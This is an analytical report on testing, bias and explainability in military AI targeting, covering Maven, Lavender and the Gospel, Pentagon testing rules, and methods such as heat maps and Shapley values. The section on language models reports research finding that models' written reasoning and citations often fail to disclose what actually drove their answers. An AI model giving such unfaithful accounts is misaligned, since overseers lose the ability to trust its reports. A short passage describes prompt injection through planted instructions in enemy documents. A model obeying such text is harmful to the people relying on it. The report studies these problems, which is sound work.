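When a system completes every trial without failing, testers can divide three by the number of trials to get an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in ten thousand takes about 30,000. Few military tests with real vehicles and crews could be that large.

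A failure rate of 1 percent can still matter a great deal. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Nobody has published a failure rate for that work, but 1 percent would have meant about ten wrong targets in a day.

The calculation also assumes independent trials. Three hundred frames of the same ten trucks, filmed on one afternoon, are closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent. Even independent trials show only how the system performs in conditions like those tested, so a summer test gives a commander no assurance about how it will perform in snow.

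### Published accuracy figures for Maven

Very few test results for Maven are public. The earliest come from December 2017, when analysts first used it on video from a small ScanEagle drone at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the software identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 percent of the time after a few days. Just over a week into the trial, after six updates, it was right about 80 percent of the time. The improvement shows how quickly developers could adapt the software to one place, but not how well the updated version would have worked elsewhere.

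A later set of figures is better known. Military Times wrote in March 2026 that Maven correctly identifies roughly 60 percent of objects overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Kane and Chaudhry trace the comparison to evaluations by the XVIII Airborne Corps.

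Accounts of these figures differ. Toh and Ayoub, who also cite Bloomberg, describe the 60 percent as Maven's rate for identifying a tank in near-perfect conditions, and the 30 percent as its rate in falling snow. If 60 percent is instead an average over all conditions, Maven presumably did better than that on clear days, but if it was Maven's best rate, the results were considerably worse. A figure for tanks also gives little idea of how well the software recognises radars or launchers.

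None of the accounts gives a false-positive rate. If the 60 percent is sensitivity, the software would miss 8 of the 20 military vehicles in the worked example. If it is precision, four out of ten flags would be wrong. Missed vehicles require a wider search, while wrong flags require more checking of each flag.

The figures are good evidence that soldiers outperformed the detector in the corps's tests and that the detector did much worse in snow, but they are weak evidence of how well Maven performs today. Kane and Chaudhry note that nobody outside the program can say whether the gap has since closed, widened or reversed, and that the Pentagon has no independent benchmark to measure this.

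The comparison also tests software and people separately, while in practice analysts review what the software finds. A detector that finds 60 percent of the tanks in a whole province may be more useful than analysts who would find 84 percent but have time for only a tenth of the images.

### When conditions change

The 2017 trial shows that even a small change in setting can matter. The developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from the Middle East, the region where they then deployed it. Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, still found that the new location had more scrub or fewer buildings than some of the training video, and animals that were new to the software. He considered the first five days of adjustment essential. A unit that relied on the laboratory score during those days would have overestimated how well the software worked.

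The camera's position also matters. In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition tool that was right only about 25 percent of the time, although it reported 90 percent confidence. Toh and Ayoub explain that the test footage was shot from a different perspective than the training footage. Major General Daniel Simpson called the tool "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

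Testers have to check calibration, which is whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated detector that reports 90 percent confidence is right nine times out of ten. Calibration and accuracy can both fail in a new setting, so an analyst can't count on the detector to report lower confidence when it makes more errors.

An enemy can choose camouflage specifically to defeat a detector, which makes it different from natural obstacles such as snow. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are still camouflaged. He thinks it works better against large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. Testers can hire people to hide vehicles from the software, which is more realistic than testing it on a row of trucks at a range.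 But once enemy launcher crews learn which netting works, the earlier results no longer show how well the system would perform against them.

Predictions about people are even harder to test. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models that aren't based on physics have ever been adequately validated. Engineers can check a physics-based model by firing a shell and comparing its path with the forecast. But if a program scores a man as a probable fighter and a missile kills him, the staff may never learn whether the score was right.

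Language models are hard to test from the first step, writing a specification, because they will answer any question. Testers can't list every request a planner might make, and a summary of forty reports has no single correct wording to compare it with. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark that measures how often language models make things up. Leading models did so on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions, and on up to 94 percent of questions about things that don't exist. These aren't error rates for Maven. The benchmark dates from 2025 and asks models to answer from memory, whereas a targeting staff would supply the reports, and newer models may do better. But the wide range is a reason not to assume that a model that does well on one task will do well on another.

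Kane and Chaudhry want testers to check each new version of a model for invented facts and for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document and the model follows them. An enemy who expects American software to read their messages could plant such instructions in them. Developers release new versions every few months, and the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires adoption of leading models within 30 days of their release. That leaves little time for operator trials, let alone for correcting the faults they uncover.

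### US testing rules

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09*. It requires hardware and software tests, training, and an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It also requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies.

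The directive covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The definition mentions functions like Maven's, such as cueing operators to potential targets and prioritising them, but treats them as functions of a weapon. On the plainest reading, the rules apply to the missile that an officer fires at the launcher and not to the separate software that proposed the launcher as a target. This is less certain if a user has set up the software so that one approval triggers every remaining step, because the software and the missile then work much like a single weapon system. An update to the directive is pending, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls for tighter definitions that reflect new uses of AI.

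Even where the directive applies, its standard is vague. Toh and Ayoub point out that the 2012 version required tests to "ensure" that systems would minimise failures such as unintended attacks on civilians, while the 2023 version requires tests to "provide sufficient confidence", which they see as a weaker standard. The newer wording is more accurate about what tests can do, since no number of trials can ensure success, but it doesn't specify how many trials without a failure are sufficient.

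National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration issued in 2024, seems to fill part of the gap. Toh and Ayoub read it as covering AI that identifies targets, as long as the system doesn't also strike them. For "high-impact" uses, such as classifying someone as a terrorist, it requires impact assessments, testing and measures against bias. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements if they would seriously impede critical operations, and can renew the waiver annually without limit. In March 2026 the Trump administration was still considering how to update the memorandum. In June the president signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It called for reliable, controllable AI and standard testing methods, but also for new models to enter use within a month. Kane and Chaudhry object that it named no office to check reliability and directed no money to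 the work.

### The 2025 cuts and the defence of them

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which advises the defense secretary on tests of weapons in realistic conditions, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The armed services run many of the tests, and the office checks whether they are good enough. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended its contractor support. Kane and Chaudhry write that the office had seven days to make the change.

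Hegseth set out his reasons in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). An internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require, and he argued that they made it harder for the department to deploy the best systems quickly. The office would keep its core legal role, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

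Slow testing may force soldiers to fight with older equipment. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, lists testing and evaluation requirements among eight bottlenecks to AI adoption. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the cuts, agree that the Pentagon should have removed many non-legal barriers long ago.

The case for the cuts depends on whether the lost work was redundant, and there is little public evidence that it was. A former senior official told DefenseScoop that the memo didn't identify who had carried out the study, why the office should keep exactly 30 people or how the department had estimated the savings. In October 2025 two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous" and saw no evidence that the department had assessed their effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by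 Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* makes the plausible but unproven prediction that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the cuts save.

Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. According to Toh and Ayoub, the list had 268 systems in March 2026, including an Air Force battle-management system that relies heavily on AI. The office concentrates on major weapons and hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models, so the lack of any other capable tester may have affected targeting software more than the cuts did. The Pentagon's unit for responsible AI began building clearer testing processes in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order.

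The companies that sell the software therefore do much of the testing. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks from its vendors. Toh and Ayoub add that the Pentagon hired Scale AI, one of its suppliers of language models, to develop a framework for testing such models. Companies know their products best and can often test them faster than outsiders can. But they also have an interest in the result, and if they control the data and the model, the military may be unable to repeat their tests.

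Congress has authorised a testing sandbox, a cross-functional evaluation team and a subcommittee to assign responsibility for overseeing AI. By August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three and had set up none of them.

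## Bias in targeting data and ways to reduce it

Experts disagree about what counts as bias in an AI system, according to Blanchard and Bruun's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Some use the word neutrally, for example to describe a self-driving car that performs best in London because its developers trained it on London streets. Others reserve it for systems that treat groups of people unfairly, which is also what governments usually worry about when they raise bias in talks on military AI.

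A biased system can flag civilians as fighters or miss civilians near a target. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives examples of both. Software that associates groups of armed young men with the enemy may flag a hunting party. It may also miss people in wheelchairs if it was trained on few images of them, and the commander will then underestimate the harm a strike would do.

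### What is known about Lavender

Israel's Lavender system is the most widely discussed case. According to +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation with Local Call, the software rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. It reported that Lavender, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. It also reported that about two weeks into the war, the army gave officers general approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind a rating. One officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man.

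The Israeli military denies most of this. In a statement that The Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The military says that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. These directives don't rule out the practice that the officers described, because analysts can skip a required check.

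The Israeli military's denial that it uses AI for prediction is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rates people on their suspected links to militants. The military first used it in Gaza in 2021. According to +972 Magazine, he also stressed that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool is either Lavender or based on the same technology.

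The evidence for how officers used Lavender during the war is weaker. Human Rights Watch couldn't document when and where the military used its digital tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. The Guardian's version of the story isn't independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its accounts with the paper (Fortune, 2024). The officers' accounts also conflict on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks in.

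Even less is known about the Gospel, which marks buildings. It can generate targets "almost automatically", according to a +972 investigation excerpted in Longreads' *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023). The military acknowledges using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace" in an article archived by the AI Incident Database. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably learns in the same way as Lavender. The buildings it marks reportedly include the family homes of suspected militants, so wrongly suspecting a man could put his relatives' house on a target list.

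### Where the bias comes from

An army has the most data on the people and places it watches most closely. Before it sent ground forces into northern Gaza in 2023, the Israeli military tracked more than a million mobile phones to estimate how many residents had left each part of the territory. Human Rights Watch points out that many people couldn't charge their phones because Israel had cut the power lines, so an area could look emptier than it was. Data that the military apparently put online by mistake also contained population figures matching a ten-year-old census, although Human Rights Watch couldn't confirm how the military used them. War also makes population data out of date. According to SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to 30 percent during a conflict.

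The next source of bias is the labels. The Unit 8200 presentation described a method called positive unlabeled learning. Developers give the software a list of people they believe are militants and unlabelled data on everyone else. The software finds characteristics that people on the list share and rates the rest of the population by how closely they match. Wrongly including someone on the list therefore also affects people who resemble them. The method also leaves testers without a group of confirmed civilians, which they need to measure how often the software flags civilians by mistake.

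A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Gaza's civil defence is its fire and rescue service, and its crews work for the Hamas-run government. The source objected that this would lead the software to flag other people whose phone records resembled those of rescue workers.

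Phone data doesn't directly show who belongs to an armed group, so developers also have to choose traits that stand in for membership. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, suggests traits such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Some of these may be informative in peacetime, but people who have fled their homes also change addresses and lose, swap and lend phones. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Other sources said it flagged police officers, militants' relatives and people with the same name and nickname as a militant.

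The same trait can also mean different things in different communities. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of prepaid phone cards, which software might treat as a sign of enemy status even though many migrant workers use them. SIPRI adds that if a person with a sensory or intellectual impairment shouts or fails to respond, software may classify this as hostile.

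Officers then set the threshold, the rating above which a person becomes a potential target. B. said they were under constant pressure to produce more targets and lowered the threshold on days when they ran short. Without any change to the model, the software then began to flag "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers" as potential targets.

Finally, the results of past decisions can become training data. Maven's developers use analysts' decisions to improve its detectors, which will reinforce any error that analysts routinely accept. SIPRI warns that a system that learns this way may reproduce its users' preferences. The risk would be greater with a system that rates people. If staff record every man killed in a strike as a militant and add him to the list of known militants, the next version will flag more people like him. The public accounts of Lavender don't establish whether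 this happened.

### Lavender's reported error rate

Before the general approval, according to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. This figure is the system's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. If precision had stayed the same when the list reached 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them would have been listed by mistake.

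The real error rate could have been higher. Officers later moved the threshold, and lowering it usually raises the share of wrong flags. The result also depends on what the checkers meant by affiliation. A job with a Hamas-run ministry doesn't in itself make someone a lawful target, so if the checkers counted rescue workers as Hamas, as the training list reportedly did, they would have recorded some wrong flags as correct.

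The reported check on each target could catch only some errors. Officers confirmed that the person was male because they believed the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so flagging a woman was probably a mistake. This protected women from being targeted themselves, but any male civilian whom Lavender flagged would pass the check.

### The same error rates in two districts

The same error rates can give very different results in different places, as with launchers and lorries in the farming valley. Suppose software rates the residents of two districts of 1,000 people each, one with 100 fighters and the other with 10. In both districts, it flags 90 percent of fighters (its sensitivity) and 5 percent of civilians (its false-positive rate).

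| | District with 100 fighters | District with 10 fighters |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Civilians flagged | 45 of 900 | about 50 of 990 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 67% | 15% |

A civilian has a 5 percent chance of being flagged in either district, so a tester who compared the error rates would find no bias. But civilians make up about 33 percent of the people flagged in the district with 100 fighters and about 85 percent in the district with 10. If officers attacked everyone on both lists, they would hit one civilian for every two fighters in the first district and more than five civilians for every fighter in the second. A tester who pooled the results would report that 51 percent of flagged people were fighters, which is well below the true share in the first district and far above it in the second.

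Lavender's reported 90 percent accuracy is a pooled figure of this kind. Even if the figure was correct for Gaza as a whole, accuracy could have been much lower in neighbourhoods with few militants.

### Proposed remedies and their limits

No one appears to have published measurements of any remedy's effect on bias in a military targeting system, so the case for each remedy rests on how it is supposed to work. SIPRI based its proposals on existing literature, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. DCAF (2026), a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces, reported on a roundtable where 36 experts discussed gender-related bias, among other subjects. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), found plenty of evidence of bias in civilian AI but less research on military uses.

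Bruun and Bo argue that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians can oblige armed forces to address bias. SIPRI adds that a negligent failure to take reasonable steps may be a violation, even if nobody intended the harm. On this view, a commander who knows that her software tends to flag rescue workers can't treat the next such error as unforeseeable. The law of war also prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, religion and sex, but lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers targeting or only the treatment of people in an army's power, such as prisoners.

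UNIDIR's *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) recommends auditing military AI systems for bias. In a data audit, somebody other than the developers examines where the data came from, who labelled it and whom it leaves out. An auditor with access to Lavender's training list could have found the rescue workers on it. But whether they belonged there depended on the army's definition of an operative, which an auditor could object to but might not have the power to change. Companies may also refuse to disclose their training data. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without that disclosure, but it isn't clear how many states would refuse.

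More varied data should help most where examples are missing. Developers can add images of wheelchairs or local religious buildings fairly easily, but some examples, such as fighters surrendering, are scarce in any war. Bruun and Bo warn that collecting data about how local people live and communicate may mean more surveillance of the population the data is supposed to protect. More data would not have corrected Lavender's reported labelling problem, since the software would have learned the same loose definition from a larger list.

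Testing by group means measuring errors separately for groups such as women, children, religious minorities or residents of each district. It could reveal differences that an average hides, but results for small groups are less certain. If a detector finds all 30 wheelchair users in a test, testers can conclude only that it probably misses no more than about 10 percent of wheelchair users in general. For software that rates people as fighters, testers also need to know who actually was a fighter, and in many cases nobody does. They also have to decide which measure to compare, because the choice can change the result. The two districts had equal false-positive rates but very different precision.

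Commanders could respond to that difference by setting a higher threshold where fighters are rare. Suppose that in the district with 10 fighters, the software then flags 6 of them and only 3 of the 990 civilians. Precision rises to 67 percent, the same as in the other district, but the software misses 4 fighters, who may kill people later. The staff would also need to know roughly how many fighters live in each district, which is partly what they want to learn from the software. B.'s account suggests that officers under pressure to produce targets shouldn't be able to lower the threshold themselves.

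Developers can also ban certain traits as inputs, such as religion or the use of a prepaid phone. The software may still pick up the same information indirectly, for example by using neighbourhood as a substitute for religion. SIPRI notes that AI systems can find correlations in these indicators that their designers never intended. A ban can also make testing harder, because testers without records of people's religion can't check whether the errors affect mostly people of one faith.

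A stricter approach would ban certain uses of the software. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which would exclude attacks on people. For decision support, they preferred that users cross-check the output against other sources. An army could apply the stricter limit to decision support too and refuse to nominate anyone as a target because of a score. It would probably miss some fighters, and its analysts would bring biases of their own. B. told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, but to find out, testers would have to give the software and the analysts the same cases and compare whom each wrongly flagged.

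## How AI systems explain their outputs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI in May 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give the example of an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software that searches large amounts of data, and who has to decide which ones to report. DARPA wanted such users to understand why the software picked an item, what the software's strengths and weaknesses are, and how it will behave in future. Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

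The teams followed three strategies. Some changed neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise, and some built models simple enough to understand directly. Others treated a finished model as a black box, varied its inputs and inferred an approximate explanation from how the outputs changed. The third approach suits armed forces whose suppliers won't disclose how their software works.

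The programme ended in 2021 with many methods but no general solution. Its managers concluded that different users need different explanations and that there was no settled way to measure whether an explanation works. Turek, the programme's last manager, reports in the slide set *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in its user studies. Those studies tested how explanations affect people, and different tests are needed to check whether an explanation accurately reflects the model.

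### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. For the launcher, the analyst might see her satellite image with a red patch over the launch tube. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, describes two ways to make such maps. One uses the network's internal signals, such as gradients, which measure how much the output score would change if a pixel changed slightly. The other hides random parts of the image thousands of times, records the score each time and colours the parts that tend to be visible when the score is high, so it needs no access to the network's internals.

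*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes how a classifier labelled a photograph of a whaling boat. The classifier gave 28 percent confidence to "training ship", which the paper counts as civilian, and 20 percent to "patrol boat", which is military. The heat map for the military label highlighted the harpoon at the front, and the map for the civilian label highlighted the rigging. With the map directing him to the harpoon, an officer could zoom in and use his own knowledge of whaling to recognise the boat as a whaler. The image was chosen to illustrate this use, so it doesn't show how often heat maps help.

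A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the network's output, but not why. If it highlights the tube on a suspected launcher, it doesn't show whether the network reacted to the tube's length, colour or shadow. Users also tend to want comparisons, such as why the software chose "sports car" over "convertible", and *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that most conventional maps can't provide them. An analyst wants to know why the software labelled the object a launcher and not a lorry carrying pipes, but the maps for the two labels might highlight the same tube.

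### Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a score. A popular tool called SHAP does this with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide winnings fairly among players who cooperate. For a feature i, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only the features in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is how much adding feature i to S changes the score. The sum runs over every such set, so the Shapley value is the average change from adding i across all possible orders.

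Suppose software scores a vehicle on its heat and shape. The score is 0.10 with neither feature, 0.30 with heat alone, 0.40 with shape alone and 0.90 with both. Either feature can be added first.

| Order | Added by heat | Added by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Heat first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Shape first | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Heat gets 0.35 and shape gets 0.45. Added to the starting score of 0.10, they make up the full 0.90. The operator would typically see two bars, with the one for shape slightly longer.

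The bars are easy to misread. Without the heat reading, the model gives a score of 0.40, but an officer who suspects that the reading is wrong might subtract its 0.35 and conclude that the score should be 0.55. Heat and shape together raise the score by much more than the sum of their separate effects. The formula splits the extra amount equally between them, so the bars don't show that it depends on having both.

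To calculate a result "without heat", the software also has to replace the missing value with something, such as the average for all vehicles, and a different replacement can change the credit. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature and passes a million with 20 features, so tools usually estimate the credit or take shortcuts.

Even an exact Shapley value measures only how much a feature moved the score. A bus with a hot engine and a similar outline could produce the same two bars, and a wrecked launcher that is still burning might too. The bars don't show who is using the vehicle or who is standing next to it, so they can't establish that it is a lawful target. Maathuis, in *On Explainable AI Solutions for Targeting in Cyber Military Operations*, envisages software that rates a cyber attack as proportional or disproportional and explains its rating. A list of the factors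 behind that rating also wouldn't establish whether the expected harm is excessive.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. The software tries different changes and reports a small one that changes the output. For the vehicle, the operator might read that the score would be 0.40 without the heat signature.

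A counterfactual explanation, which shows how the output would change if an input were different, helps an officer who doubts one piece of evidence. Suppose the system flags vehicles that score above 0.50, and one vehicle needs both its shape and its heat to be flagged. If somebody lowers the threshold to 0.35, the vehicle stays flagged without the heat but not without the shape. The Shapley values are identical in both cases, so only the counterfactual shows whether the nomination depends on the heat sensor. Most cases have many possible counterfactuals, though, and the software may pick one that is unimportant or physically impossible.

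Another method retrieves labelled cases that resemble the new one. An analyst would see the suspected launcher beside the launchers and lorries that the software treats as most similar. In DARPA's programme, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built such a system for finding collapsed lungs on medical scans. It selected examples with and without the condition to teach radiologists how the algorithm decides. Turek reports that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition, so someone can understand a model quite well without knowing whether it is right.

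Showing an analyst similar cases from the training data could expose bad labels, which heat maps and bar charts can't do. If software rated a man as a militant and showed that his closest match was a rescue worker labeled as a militant, the analyst might notice the error. She would need clearance to see the rescue worker's file.

### Confidence scores and links to sources

A confidence score is the simplest information to display, because the model already produces it. It shows the operator how strongly the model favours a label, but not why. Low confidence is a useful warning. The whaling boat's scores of 28 and 20 percent were close enough to make an officer look again, but the US Air Force's "confidently wrong" recognition tool would have given no such warning. A classifier also has to divide its confidence among the labels it has. The one that assessed the whaling boat learned its labels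 from a database of fighting ships, and neither of its top two labels described a whaler.

For text, a system can retrieve intelligence reports, have a language model write an answer from them and link each claim to a report that the officer can read. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) explains why a correct link may still misrepresent where the answer came from. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training and then look for a document that agrees. The citation looks the same as if the model had used the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the idea that cited documents influenced the text as a critical, unverified assumption.

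*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that, on questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful in this sense. Training that rewarded models for correct answers didn't reduce that share.

An unfaithful link can still help an officer who is checking a target, since she can judge the cited report for herself. But it misleads her if she assumes the claim came from that report. For example, a model might have learned from old training data that a building was a barracks, and then cite last week's report because it mentions the same building. Unless she reads the report closely, she will think the claim is based on last week's information.

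### How researchers test fidelity

People may be satisfied with a false explanation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies, describes an evaluation scheme that classifies satisfaction as a measure of the user and fidelity as a measure of the explanation.

The most direct fidelity test removes whatever the explanation highlights. If testers cover the launch tube and the launcher score stays at 0.90, the tube probably mattered less than the heat map suggested. Testers also cover other patches of the same size for comparison. But a grey square over the tube makes an image unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by using an AI image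 editor to remove an object and fill in the background. To measure the effect of the editing itself, the researchers also ran images through the editor without removing anything, and the answers shifted less than when an object was removed.

If a model's answer stays the same after its input is edited, that doesn't always count against its explanation. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If an editor removes the headlights, the model should still answer "car" but stop citing the headlights.

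Another test replaces the values a network learned in training with random numbers, so that it can no longer recognise anything. A faithful heat map should then change completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods kept producing much the same map. Those maps looked like the output of a program that traces the edges of objects. An analyst could easily find such a map convincing because it outlines the vehicle.

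### Reasons written by language models

Language models can explain their outputs in ordinary sentences, which commanders may find easier to use than bar charts or coloured patches on an image. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. But a model produces these sentences the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what drove the answer.

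Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning discloses what influenced its answer by planting a hint in the question. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to an answer, such as a professor's opinion, and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint when it changed the answer. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7 percent for one model to 89.9 percent for another. For hints that cited someone's opinion, it was 53.9 percent overall.

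Targeting staff can supply such hints without meaning to. If a planner asks a model to confirm that a building is a command post, that wording may influence the answer even if the written reasons mention only intelligence reports. A keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5 percent of the models' working text but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers, so a planner who sees only the final answer would usually miss the reference.

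These percentages depend heavily on who or what does the judging. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases and got 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent. One method searched for phrases that mentioned the hint, while the strictest checked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The model that ranked first by one method ranked seventh by another. A military buyer therefore can't compare two suppliers' fidelity figures unless both used the same test.

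Other tests alter the model's reasoning by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on that reasoning.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step in a model's reasoning affected its final answer. They restarted the reasoning 50 times from each step and counted how often the model reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice checked for an error, in very similar words. The first check made no difference, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models that read the reasoning were only partly able to identify the steps that mattered. The experiments used small models and mostly mathematics, but they give reason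 to doubt that an officer could tell from a written argument which sentence the conclusion depends on.

Models' explanations of their answers about images have similar problems. *Counterfactual Tests* compared eight models that handle both images and text. Their explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal changed the answer a lot and mentioned one whose removal hardly mattered. Explanations that models wrote after answering matched the measured effects of removing objects better than reasoning they wrote beforehand, so writing the reasoning first doesn't make it more faithful.

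Ding and colleagues edited the visual evidence that each model cited for its answer, then asked the same question again. In one case, a model cited a racket's strings. They replaced the strings with a solid surface, but the model gave the same answer and still cited strings. The best of six models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 means every answer and explanation fitted the edited image. Its score fell to about 0.54 when a different language model acted as judge.

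None of these experiments tested a military system, and newer models may do better. Until somebody tests the model a headquarters uses, officers there should treat the model's written reasons as claims to check against the underlying reports.

### A design for visual reconnaissance

Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB also show how several methods could work together on one screen. In their most detailed scenario, an officer guards a military camp. An airborne sensor covers several square kilometres, and software tracks everything that moves. The map is grey so that the coloured paths of suspicious objects stand out.

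The software highlights a fast vehicle to the south and a group of people approaching from the east. Bars show which features contributed most to each threat rating, including the number of objects, their speed and their direction. When the officer clicks on the group, a window shows the system's confidence scores. The system identifies them as people with very high confidence but gives similar scores to "playing" and "running", and a slightly lower one to "digging". The window also indicates that more information is needed, so the officer points a camera at each group.

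The vehicle then turns towards the camp. Its image blinks red until the officer clicks to acknowledge the alert, and the software logs the click. The cameras show children playing in the east and armed people on a truck in the south. The system recommends asking the local police to lead the children away and taking stronger measures against the truck. These recommendations come from written rules based on the mission's rules of engagement. The officer can override them, wait, or act before they appear.

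The design usefully presents an explanation as a reason to collect better evidence, and the written rules behind a recommendation are much easier to inspect than a neural network. The white paper also argues that logging the forced clicks helps ensure informed decisions, but a click does not prove that the officer was informed. An officer who has to confirm every update may start clicking without reading.

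The white paper reports no user tests. Its screens are mock-ups, and the outcome of each event is scripted. In the camp and submarine scenarios, the software indicates uncertainty at the right moment, and a closer look then settles the matter. The paper never shows an officer using a system that is wrong but reports high confidence, such as one that wrongly identifies the children as burying a bomb.

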